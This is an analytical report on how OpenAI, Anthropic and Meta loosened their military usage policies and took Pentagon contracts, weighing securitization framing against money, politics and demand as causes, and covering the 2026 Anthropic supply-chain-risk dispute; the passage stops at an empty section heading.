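# Did national-security framing draw frontier AI developers into defense work?

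## What happened, and the explanations on offer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. At the start of 2024, most of them limited their dealings with the armed forces to some extent, partly through usage policies, their published rules for how customers may use a model. By the end of 2025, the established developers had loosened or dropped those rules. Several had contracts with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025), and executives had begun to talk about keeping AI in the hands of democracies.

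Over roughly the same period, it became normal in Washington to present AI as a matter of national security. This framing may have drawn the companies into defense work, or it may have provided the language to describe a change that had other causes, such as money, a war in Europe or a new president.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Google employees protest against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, and Google pulls back |
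| January 2024 | OpenAI deletes the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy |
| 24 October 2024 | President Biden issues a National Security Memorandum (NSM) on the use of AI for national security |
| November 2024 | Meta opens its Llama models to US defense uses; Anthropic announces a partnership with the defense-software company Palantir |
| February 2025 | Google drops its pledge not to build AI for weapons |
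| June and July 2025 | OpenAI, then Anthropic, announce agreements with the Pentagon |
| December 2025 | The Pentagon launches GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI models |
| 27 February 2026 | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; OpenAI announces a deal for the Pentagon's classified network |
| March 2026 | The Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sues |
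| August 2026 | A California judge rules for Anthropic on one of two designations |
| 25 September 2026 | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the other |
| 18 November 2026 | The government urges the full appeals court not to rehear the case |

The popular picture of a sudden joint reversal calls for some caution. Briefly's *How AI Companies Got Caught Up in US Military Efforts*, a digest of a Wired article, describes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as "united against military use of their AI tools" in early 2024. Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026) also reports that all four changed course within a year. The Wired article is an extract from Nick Srnicek's book *Silicon Empires*, and the Jacobin piece discusses the same book, so the two are closer to one account than to independent confirmation.

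### Permitting, selling, obeying

"Drawn into defense" can mean that a developer permits military use of its models, sells to the military, or comes to depend on the military or obey it. A developer can do one without the others, and a cause that explains one may not explain the rest.

AI companies set rules on whether militaries may use their models. Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, recalls in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that the company completely prohibited military use when she joined in 2021. OpenAI changed the policy in 2024, and she found the new language not specific enough. Sarah Myers West similarly called the remaining wording vague in AI Now Institute's *OpenAI quietly deletes ban on using ChatGPT for military and warfare*. Allowing military use doesn't necessarily bring in money. In November 2024, Meta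 announced that the United States and selected allies could use Llama for defense, but anyone can download Llama, so a military user doesn't have to buy it from Meta.

Selling takes more effort and is better documented. Fortune published *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* on 17 October 2024, eight months before the company got its first large Pentagon contract. Quartz's *How Big Tech learned to love America's military* put that contract at $200 million. This figure is a ceiling, and the government may end up spending far less. Anthropic's agreement followed on 14 July 2025, a date that *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) takes from the company's announcement.

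Whether a developer will obey the government becomes clear only when the two disagree. *OpenAI and Anthropic and Pentagon* (Arnett, 2026) reports that Anthropic supplied the Pentagon for eight months under a contract that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 the Pentagon demanded access for "all lawful purposes". Such an "any lawful use" clause lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, even one the developer's usage policy forbids. Anthropic refused, although it had already permitted military use and sold to the military. *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* (Dubach) dates Trump's order and OpenAI's replacement deal to the same day, 27 February.

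The government responded with two supply-chain risk designations, formal findings that let the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from its systems and contracts. The two were made under different statutes, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains, which is how Anthropic could win one ruling and lose another within a month. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports the win, and *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports the loss. Anthropic then asked the full appeals court for a rehearing (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In the latest step, the administration opposed that request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk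 Suit Rehearing Bid*).

### How an issue becomes a security threat

Securitization theory, from political science, describes how security talk leads people to accept an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) summarizes the theory and applies it to American debates about AI.

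Securitization starts when a speaker, usually someone with authority, presents a threat as a danger to the survival of something the listeners value. The theory calls this the "referent object". It was traditionally the nation-state, but it can be anything from individuals to humanity as a whole. The speaker adds urgency and asks for a measure that ordinary politics would not allow. So far this is only a "securitizing move". It succeeds if an audience, perhaps a legislature or the public, accepts that the danger justifies the measure.

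In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. In this example, the commission is the speaker, China's progress is the threat, the United States is the thing to protect, Congress is the audience, and a crash program is the exceptional measure. If Congress does not act, the commission has only made a move.

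Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells stress that, in securitization theory, securitizing an issue means persuasively portraying it as a matter of survival, whether or not survival is at stake.

An AI developer could have more than one role in this scheme. It may be the audience, persuaded by officials that the country needs it. It may also be a speaker, warning the government about China or about its own technology and asking for contracts, chips or lighter regulation in return. The claim that framing drew developers into defense means something different in each case. If the developer was the speaker, the framing can hardly be an outside force that acted on it, and one has to ask why it chose to talk that way. In the 2026 dispute, a developer had a third role, because the government treated it as the threat.

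### What the American language of AI security looks like

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analyzed 25 texts from US government bodies, technical and scientific organizations and experts, and the press (CNN and The New York Times). They labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk" or "adversary". Most of the codes came from securitization theory, and the researchers added the others after a first round of reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

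The codes "security" (1,367 occurrences) and "risk" (1,135) were much more common than "control" (659), "militarization" (575), "regulation" (457), "threat" (383) and "adversary" (255). The pairings are more informative than the totals. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" 7 times and with "adversary" once. "Militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times, even though "adversary" was a much rarer code than "risk".

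The two researchers use patterns like these to distinguish threat-based from risk-based language. Threat-based language describes a direct danger, usually from an identifiable enemy, and supports exceptional measures such as secrecy. Risk-based language describes conditions that could lead to harm, often without an enemy, and supports precautions and safety margins. Two official documents show the contrast. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.32% of all codings and "militarization" 1.60%. In the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the President and Congress, the shares were 3.34% and 10.67%, and the text referred to China 696 times.

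Security arguments about AI differ over who needs protecting. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as a threat to all of humanity. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, focused on protecting the "free world" and presented the United States as threatened by rivals such as China.

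The most useful distinction for explaining what moved developers is between two framings of the danger. In the catastrophic-risk framing, the danger is AI itself, for example because it could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or because people could lose control of it. In the rivalry framing, the danger is an adversary's lead in AI, usually China's. This distinction differs slightly from the one between risk-based and threat-based language. The executive order and the extinction statement both describe dangers from the technology itself, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the order as mainly risk-based and the statement as threat-based.

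The two framings can lead to opposite policies. Fear of the technology is a reason to test it, restrict it and perhaps slow it down, while fear of a rival's lead is a reason to build faster and put the results to military use. Some measures fit both framings. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that makes AI companies protect their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft by China. The motive would be rivalry, but the measure would also keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists.

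The study provides limited evidence about companies. Its three groups of sources do not include the developers, so it shows the language around them, not what they said or believed. Its first version dates from November 2024, before most of the contracts. Long documents contribute more codings than short ones, so the totals depend heavily on which reports were included. A word count also cannot show that an audience accepted the framing, which is the step that matters in the theory. The study notes that threat-based documents came mostly from Trump's first term and risk-based ones from Biden's, but calls the pattern inconclusive.

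*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) offers limited evidence. It examines what major AI companies wrote when the federal government asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and finds that the companies had thoroughly adopted the national-security framing. But they wrote those comments in 2025, after OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google had already changed their rules. They may also have been telling officials what officials wanted to hear, since the administration's vice president had just warned in Paris of hostile foreign adversaries turning AI into a weapon.

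### Six explanations

If the catastrophic-risk framing drew developers in, it probably did so through their need for expertise. A company that fears its model could help someone make a biological weapon needs specialists to check, and some of what those specialists know is secret. So the company approaches the security agencies, hires people with clearances and learns how to work on a classified network, a government computer system for secret information on which each model needs separate authorization. Selling to the same agencies is then a much smaller step. A harsher route is also possible. If the technology is as dangerous as its makers claim, the state may conclude that it should not leave control with them. A Trump-aligned think tank took roughly this position in November 2026, when it backed the Pentagon in court and cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats from frontier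 models (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

Framing AI as a rivalry with China changes what it means to refuse defense work. In 2018 a Google engineer could see declining Pentagon work as staying out of war. If China's armed forces will use the same technology regardless, declining begins to look like helping China. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, describes a rise of "patriotic tech", in which American companies that once presented themselves as neutral and global now offer the government support in its competition with China. Public Seminar's 2026 review of Srnicek's book describes a similar turn from free trade and free-flowing data to techno-nationalism. But companies can also use talk of China for other purposes, such as opposing regulation, without caring much about defense work. Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a legal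 research institute, observes in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) that leading AI companies frame too much regulation as a national security liability.

One explanation is government demand, which doesn't require developers to have changed their minds about defense work. The Pentagon wanted the technology and made it easier to sell. Chatham House traces official appeals to Silicon Valley back to the 2010s, when the Obama administration created the Defense Innovation Unit to help technology companies get military funding quickly. A Brookings Institution analysis, reported in GZERO Media's *The AI military-industrial complex is here* (2024), found that federal contracts related to AI grew from $355 million in the year to August 2022 to $4.6 billion a year later. The increase came before OpenAI changed its policy, as this explanation requires.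 But the Pentagon also wanted Google's help in 2018, and Google pulled back, so demand alone does not explain why companies agreed when they did.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed military planners and investors that cheap drones and commercial systems such as the Starlink satellite network were effective in battle. Chatham House cites an estimate that defense startups with venture capital backing in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. The effect on developers of general-purpose models would be mostly indirect. Defense startups and contractors would become eager partners, and funders who once avoided the sector would stop objecting to it. The timing fits this explanation loosely at best, because OpenAI changed its policy almost two years after the invasion, and the record investment came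 after the developers had already moved into defense work.

Critics tend to favor commercial gain as the explanation. Jacobin calls the prospect of Pentagon money "too tempting to refuse", and Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) describes founding principles giving way to a contest for market share. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted more than $5.8 billion that the Pentagon earmarked for nine AI companies in the last fiscal year. However, its sample is not a list of frontier developers, so the total does not show what OpenAI or Anthropic earned. The explanation also becomes too broad if "gain" includes prestige, goodwill and contracts that might come in ten years, because almost any decision would then fit it.

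Political pressure covers both the wish to please an administration and the fear of what it might do. Trump cannot have started the industry's turn, which Quartz dates from his election victory in November 2024, because OpenAI had deleted its ban ten months earlier and was pitching to the military before the vote. He may well have sped it up. The threats became explicit in 2026. Schneier notes in *Anthropic and the Pentagon* that the administration also threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, a law that might have forced the company to drop contract terms the Pentagon had already accepted.

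The explanations lead one to expect different things. In the table, "limits" are uses that a company has said it will not allow.

| Explanation | Timing | Stated reasons | Differences between companies | When the military wants something beyond a company's limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk framing | Moves follow warnings about dangerous capabilities and official testing, under either party | Weapons of mass destruction, testing, loss of control | Companies that warn most work with security agencies first | The company keeps helping with safety tests but refuses uses it thinks dangerous, even at a cost |
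| Rivalry framing | Moves follow signs of Chinese progress | China, democratic leadership | Companies that talk most about China go furthest | The company usually gives way, because a refusal would help the rival |
| Government demand | Moves follow new budgets, programs and buying rules | Requests from officials, practical usefulness | Companies whose products suit the military's needs sign first | The result depends on whether the Pentagon has another supplier |
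| Ukraine war and defense investment | Moves come after 2022, with defense startups ahead of model developers | Battlefield lessons, help for allies | Companies close to defense investors and contractors move first | The company gives way on drones and targeting, where the war showed their value |
| Commercial gain | Moves come when costs rise or a competitor signs | Almost any reason that sounds good | Companies that most need revenue or government customers go first | The company gives way if the contract is worth more than the staff and customers it would lose |
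| Political pressure | Moves cluster after the 2024 election and after specific threats | The administration's own vocabulary | Companies with most to lose from federal decisions go furthest | The company gives way as threats grow, and one that refuses suffers for it |

These are tendencies, and some are weak. The rivalry row, for instance, has an exception. A developer might believe that democracies must lead in AI and also that they should not put their own citizens under mass surveillance. Its commitment to democracy would then support both the contract and the refusal.

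### Why the explanations can combine

Several of the causes could have been needed at once. The war in Ukraine may have convinced planners to buy commercial technology, which put more money on offer, while talk of China may have made the sale easier to defend to employees who might have walked out in 2018. In that case, neither money nor framing would explain the change alone, because employee opposition might have deterred developers without the framing, and they might not have tried to overcome it without a buyer. Judging the importance of any one cause means asking what a developer would probably have done without it.

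Each step a developer takes toward defense work may also have a different cause. A developer might change its rules because it believes the argument about China, pursue contracts because competitors have them, and then accept an "any lawful use" clause because it has seen what happened to Anthropic. Chatham House attributes the companies' new interest in military work to a mix of high government spending, the prestige of military technology and a more dangerous world in which governments urge companies to do their "patriotic duty".

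Companies' public explanations are limited evidence of their reasons, because they are easy to give and have to satisfy employees, customers and officials at once. Shoker argues that developers keep their military policies vague to preserve "optionality" for their leaders. She recalls that Google described its Project Maven software as "non-offensive" in 2018, and offers two readings of such language: companies use it to quiet criticism, or they misunderstand how people and machines share decisions in war. The wording alone doesn't show which reading is right.

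A company's stated reason deserves more weight if the company gave it before there was anything to gain, or acted on it despite real losses. Anthropic's refusal seems to fit the second case. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) says the losses included federal agencies, defense contractors and revenue from classified networks. Other motives are still possible. Salon (2026) reports one commentator's suggestion that the company may be betting on better treatment from a Democratic administration in 2029, though he also points to its founding agenda as an explanation. Shoker reads a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as leaving room for fully autonomous weapons once the technology is reliable enough, which would make that limit a judgment about current models rather than a lasting principle. The refusal is therefore evidence against the idea that Anthropic would do whatever brought in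 revenue that year or whatever the administration demanded, but much weaker evidence against a longer-term commercial calculation.

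## How OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta rewrote their rules on military use

A developer normally has to permit military use before it can sell to the military, so changes in usage policies are early evidence of why the companies took up defense work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all began to permit some defense or intelligence work in 2024. OpenAI deleted a ban on military use, while Anthropic kept its bans but reserved the right to make exceptions. Meta announced that American defense agencies could use its models, although the models' terms had prohibited it.

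### OpenAI: from a ban to case-by-case approval

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI prohibited any "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The news site The Intercept, which first reported the change, compared the old and new texts. In the new version, OpenAI told people not to use its service to harm themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. The weapons ban survived, and its wording became slightly broader, since the old example mentioned only development. OpenAI removed the rule against military activity as such. A navy office that drafted purchase orders with ChatGPT would have broken the old rule, at least on a literal reading, but not the new one.

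The deletion was easy to miss because OpenAI reorganized the whole policy that day. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024), written for Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to online terms, describes the policy's new structure but doesn't mention the military. In its changelog, OpenAI wrote only that it had made the policies clearer and more specific to each service.

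Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, first said the rewrite was an attempt to state principles that people could easily remember and apply. He later added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national-security uses that fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a fuller version of this statement in Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*, OpenAI said it was "already working with DARPA" on ways to secure the open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on, and that it had been unclear whether the old rule against "military" uses allowed this.

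That problem is plausible, but OpenAI didn't need to delete the ban to solve it. It could have kept the rule and added an exception for defensive cybersecurity, much as Anthropic did for intelligence analysis a few months later. Felix also said the company wanted "the ability to have these discussions", which suggests it had more than one project in mind.

OpenAI later introduced an approval requirement in place of its earlier ban. Its policy effective 29 October 2025 prohibited use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". OpenAI described that update as a move to one set of rules for all its products. The latest version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on 20 November 2026 and extends the approval requirement to law enforcement. It bans the development, procurement and use of weapons, including conventional ones. However, OpenAI may now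 grant a partner an exception to some of its restrictions after reviewing the partner's identity, intended use and safeguards. Each exception covers only that partner and that use.

OpenAI also published separate principles for national-security partnerships in 2026. Under them, the company refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions (including decisions to use force) made without appropriate human judgment, and attempts to evade the law or oversight. It does not rule out offensive military operations, and it describes uses related to targeting as "not categorically disallowed". When asked about the deletion in January 2024, the company had stressed that nobody, including the military, could use its tools to develop or use weapons.

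### Anthropic: a general rule with contractual exceptions

Anthropic restricted particular uses but never banned "military" use as such. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) did not let customers "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons", track a person's communications without consent, or use the company's Claude models for "battlefield management applications". An army could have used Claude for office work, but the policy did not exempt government agencies from these restrictions.

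Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), published on 10 May, announced a new version of the policy that took effect on 6 June, with the stated goal of making it clearer. The post covers elections, privacy, minors and police use, but does not discuss military or intelligence agencies. Anthropic also removed the word "utilize" from the weapons rule and added "produce" and "modify", without explaining why. The change may have been editorial, because Anthropic kept its bans on battlefield management and on facilitating violence.

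The more important change to Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) was a paragraph in which the company reserves the right to sign contracts with certain governments, adapting its restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers. Only one of two archived versions with the same effective date includes this paragraph, so Anthropic seems to have added it after first publishing the policy, without changing the date.

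Anthropic described the first exceptions in a mid-2024 announcement that its models were available through Amazon's cloud marketplace for US intelligence agencies. An exception works in roughly this way:

1. The general usage policy applies to every customer.
2. Anthropic decides whether a particular agency qualifies for different terms.
3. The two sides sign a contract that lifts or changes named restrictions for that agency.
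4. Every restriction that the contract does not change stays in force.

In 2024, Anthropic began allowing its models to be used for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were fighting human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomacy to prevent it. It kept its restrictions on disinformation, the design or use of weapons, censorship, and malicious cyber operations.

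Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a help page dated 16 March, lists the criteria for choosing agencies. Anthropic considers whether the model suits the task, what legal powers the agency has, whether the agency will keep talking to the company, what safeguards exist, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency faces. The page adds domestic surveillance to the list of uses that stay forbidden. It also limits exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, part of Anthropic's own scheme for matching safeguards to how dangerous a model could be.

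Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns* reports that in 2025 Anthropic revised its general usage policy to name high-yield explosives and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, where it had previously referred to weapons in general. Anthropic's own summary, *Usage policy update* (2025), deals mostly with cyberattacks, AI agents and political content, and presents the new wording on law enforcement as a clearer statement of existing limits.

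The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* goes further, prohibiting software for operating weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", and the mounting of weapons on drones. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, dates this version to 12 November 2026, so the public rules became stricter on this point in the same year that Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon. But the policy still contains the paragraph on government contracts, and a military customer's real limits depend on its contract.

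### Meta: permission for one country's military

Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses. On 4 November 2024, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, announced that US defense and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) names 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and the drone maker Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to help technicians diagnose aircraft faults, and Scale AI was adapting it to support missions such as planning operations and finding adversaries' vulnerabilities.

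Clegg wrote that countries should use AI for national security ethically and in line with international law, and he referred to a political declaration on responsible military AI that the United States and many of its allies had endorsed. Unlike Anthropic, he did not publish a list of forbidden military uses, which leaves most of the judgment to the government using the model.

On 1 November, three days before Meta's announcement, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an older Llama model. Gizmodo connected the two events and called the announcement a shift away from Meta's acceptable use policy. The Reuters report would have embarrassed Meta, and it may have affected the announcement's timing or patriotic tone. It is unlikely to explain the decision itself, because several partners were already working with Llama and recruiting all 14 would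 have taken more than three days.

The Chinese case also showed that Meta could do little to enforce its ban. The ban applied to Chinese military researchers as much as to American ones, but anyone who has downloaded Llama can run it without asking Meta. For the same reason, later changes to Meta's terms can have little effect on the copies that defense agencies already have.

Fortune (2024) read the announcement as part of a commercial fight over which AI models can be called "open source". It counted 13 uses of the phrase in the body of Clegg's post and noted that Llama did not meet the definition set by the Open Source Initiative, which introduced the term. On this reading, Meta wanted the government's support for its way of releasing models. Clegg's post partly supports this, because he argued that a global open-source standard would emerge whatever Washington did and that it should be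 an American one.

### An analyst and two requests

Suppose an analyst at a US military intelligence agency asks a model to summarize a batch of intercepted foreign messages. She then asks it to use them to propose targets for a strike. The table applies each company's rules to both requests. Some answers depend on how the rules are interpreted.

| Rules | Summarizing the messages | Proposing targets |
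|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before 10 January 2024 | No, because the use is military | No |
| OpenAI, after 10 January 2024 | Unclear | Probably not, if proposing a target counts as using a weapon |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Yes, if OpenAI approves | Possibly, if OpenAI approves after closer scrutiny |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Probably not, because the people tracked did not consent | No |
| Anthropic, mid-2024, with a contract | Yes, as foreign intelligence analysis | No |
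| Anthropic, November 2026 | Only with a contract | Not under the general policy, though a contract might allow it |
| Meta, before November 2024 | No | No |
| Meta, after November 2024 | Yes | Apparently yes, within the law |

Anthropic's general policy forbids tracking people's communications without their consent. Targets of foreign intelligence don't give that consent, so Anthropic needed an exception even for the summary.

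OpenAI's position after January 2024 is less clear. Its spokesperson told Engadget that the company did not allow "communications surveillance", but an analyst could argue that she is only reading the results of surveillance somebody else did. OpenAI's policy also at one point restricted the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals". Gizmodo relayed a report that this wording might allow legal monitoring, and that Anthropic's surveillance ban was broader, with fewer exceptions.

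The companies differ more clearly on the request for targets. Under OpenAI's 2026 principles, the answer depends on how close the system is to the use of force and whether people can effectively manage it. A tool that suggests targets for an officer to examine might be allowed. OpenAI would not support a system that finds and attacks targets by itself without appropriate human authorization, although it does not require a human decision on every action.

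According to Anthropic's help page, its restrictions on the use of weapons remain even when it makes an exception for intelligence work. But its contracts seem to have allowed more than the page suggests. AI Spectrum India, in its account of the company's statement during the 2026 dispute, reports that defense and intelligence agencies used Claude for operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic said it refused only two uses in its Pentagon contracts, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that it supported partially autonomous defense systems. This is hard to reconcile with a general ban on using Claude for weapons. Either the contracts lifted more restrictions than the page's one example suggests, or the company understood "use of weapons" quite narrowly.

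### Vague wording and weak enforcement

Critics objected to OpenAI's new wording as soon as it appeared. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, had worked with OpenAI researchers on a 2022 paper that warned about military use. She thought the new policy put legality ahead of safety, because developing weapons and fighting wars are often lawful. Language models often produce false information, so she expected military use to lead to imprecise operations and more civilian casualties.

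Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, focused on OpenAI's change in wording from "military and warfare" to "weapons", which could let the company support military infrastructure as long as the work did not directly involve developing a weapon. She considered it disingenuous to contribute to a warfighting platform while claiming to have nothing to do with weapons, since command and control systems are part of how a weapon works.

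Felix replied that the ban on developing and using weapons also applied to the military. This answers the worry that OpenAI now allowed any military use, but not Suchman's concern about military work that doesn't involve developing or using weapons. Felix also declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use, a question the old text had settled.

OpenAI's ban on military use may have restricted less than its wording implied. The Intercept reported in 2023 that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban. In January 2024, it reported that custom ChatGPT bots suggested US military personnel were already using the technology to speed up paperwork. Deleting the ban may have brought the rule closer to practice. That would make the change less dramatic, but it doesn't answer the objection that the new rule was vague.

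Developers enforce their policies partly through training. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes how they filter training data and train models to refuse certain requests. OpenAI did both with GPT-4. These methods work best when a request is recognizably bad, such as a question about making a bomb. A model asked to summarize a batch of messages for an agency cannot reliably determine whether the agency had legal authority to collect them, or whether the summary will end up in a targeting file.

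Developers therefore also rely on monitoring customers, and secrecy makes that harder. OpenAI acknowledges in its principles that there are highly sensitive environments "where our visibility may appropriately be limited". When the company announced its deal for the Pentagon's classified network, The Intercept (2026) reported OpenAI's claims about surveillance and autonomous weapons and told readers not to expect any proof of them.

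OpenAI says it does not rely on a usage policy alone. In its account of the Pentagon agreement, it criticized other labs, without naming them, for treating usage policies as their main safeguard in national-security work. It also published contract language, though the passage quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre begins by allowing "all lawful purposes". In its principles, OpenAI adds technical measures such as audit logs and says government oversight officials should be able to see how agencies use high-risk systems.

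OpenAI (2026) also said, in a written reply to Amnesty International in June 2026, that it had long prohibited automating high-stakes national-security decisions without human review. An unofficial copy of OpenAI's older *Usage policies* (2023) lists "high risk government decision-making" as prohibited, with no exception for decisions that humans review. OpenAI therefore seems to have moved from a flat ban to a conditional one on this point too.

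### The reasons the companies gave

| Change | Main stated reason | Framing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deletes the military ban, January 2024 | Clarity; cybersecurity work with DARPA | Neither |
| Anthropic revises its general policy, May 2024 | Clarity | Neither |
| Anthropic creates exceptions for agencies, mid-2024 | Useful public services, peace and security | Neither as the main reason; safety concerns in the background |
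| Meta opens Llama to defense, November 2024 | American leadership over China; an open-source standard | Rivalry |
| Anthropic revises its general policy, August 2025 | Clarity; new risks from AI agents and cyberattacks | Neither for military use |
| OpenAI requires approval for national-security uses, October 2025 | One set of rules for all products | Neither |
| OpenAI publishes national-security principles, 2026 | Helping democracies keep up with authoritarian states; limiting state power | Mainly rivalry |

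All three companies loosened their rules in 2024, but only Meta gave geopolitical rivalry as a main justification. OpenAI now makes a similar argument in its principles, warning that the balance of power could shift against democracy if authoritarian states get advanced AI and the United States and its allies do not. But it published that argument about two years after it deleted its ban on military use in January 2024. Its executives may well have believed the argument then. At the time, The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* mentioned China and the war in Ukraine as likely reasons for the growth of military AI, but OpenAI's spokespeople did not make that connection.

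Concern about catastrophic risk was part of Anthropic's case for working with governments, but in the rules themselves it mostly limits what is allowed. Anthropic's mid-2024 announcement said that working with governments was essential to a safe transition to transformative AI, and mentioned that the UK's AI Safety Institute had tested a model before release. This is close to the way fear of the technology could lead a company to work with security agencies. In its rules, though, Anthropic restricted exceptions to models at a lower safety level, and it added biological and nuclear weapons to its policy to forbid more uses.

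A company could cite "clarity" to justify almost any rewrite, so the circumstances of these changes are more informative. OpenAI was already working with DARPA when it removed the words that might have forbidden the work, and Anthropic announced its exceptions together with a new way for intelligence agencies to buy its models. Both companies had a government customer, or the prospect of one, before they said anything publicly about rivals.

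## How the models reached military users

Even if a developer permits military use, soldiers and analysts can use its model only on computers approved for the task. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by "Impact Level", and each level has its own security requirements. As DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) explains, Impact Level 5 (IL5) covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. IL6 covers classified data, and IL7 covers top secret and other highly sensitive material. A clerk drafting a supply plan might need only IL5, while an analyst summarizing intercepted messages would probably need IL6 or above.

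Commercial models reached these systems by three main routes.

| Route | Who signs | Who hosts the model | Whose terms apply | What the developer can see or switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resale | The agency and a cloud provider or defense software firm, which has its own agreement with the developer | The reseller or its cloud provider | The reseller's terms and the developer's usage policy, with any agreed exceptions | Probably little on a classified network |
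| Prototype agreement | The Pentagon and the developer | The developer, a cloud partner or the government, depending on the project | Whatever the two sides negotiate | More while the developer's own staff do the work, less once the model is on a classified network |
| Department-wide platform | The Pentagon and each supplier | The Pentagon runs the platform; a supplier may run the model on its own cloud | The Pentagon's rules for its staff and its contract with the supplier | Potentially a lot if the supplier runs the cloud, unless the contract prevents it |

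Some of the last column is inference, because the companies publish little about it. Classified networks normally have no connection to the public internet, so a developer can't monitor or disable a model from its own offices as it can on its ordinary service. It has to rely on logs that the host or the customer chooses to share. Its main leverage is probably that it can refuse to supply updates or renew a contract.

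### Resale through Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir

Large technology companies were selling to the armed forces long before there was demand for chatbots on classified networks. Chatham House cites an estimate that the Pentagon signed contracts worth $53 billion with them between 2018 and 2022. A young AI company could avoid years of paperwork by selling through one of these suppliers. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) made a similar point about firms that had already mastered the government's complex contracting requirements.

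OpenAI's models reached military users through Microsoft. According to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025), the government approved Microsoft's OpenAI-enabled Azure services for the highest security classification months before OpenAI won its own Pentagon contract in June 2025.

Anthropic reached military users through Amazon and Palantir. On 7 November 2024, the three companies announced that US intelligence and defense agencies would be able to use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's AI Platform. Palantir said one purpose was to process large amounts of complex data. The models ran in Palantir's IL6 environment on Amazon's cloud, according to TechPowerUp's copy of the press release, *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024). In April 2025, Palantir added the Claude application to FedStart,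 its program for getting other companies' software into government.

An analyst using this route opens Palantir's software, which sends her request to a copy of Claude on Amazon's servers. Anthropic can influence how Claude responds and is used through training and contract terms, but the analyst reaches the model through two other companies. The release did not explain what Anthropic could see or switch off.

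DefenseScoop writes that the 2026 dispute reportedly arose from disagreements over whether and how the military was applying Claude in certain operations. This suggests that Anthropic could not watch the system directly, since it should otherwise have been easy to settle whether Claude was being used. By then, Claude was part of Palantir's toolkit for Maven, the program Google had backed away from in 2018.

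### OpenAI and Anduril

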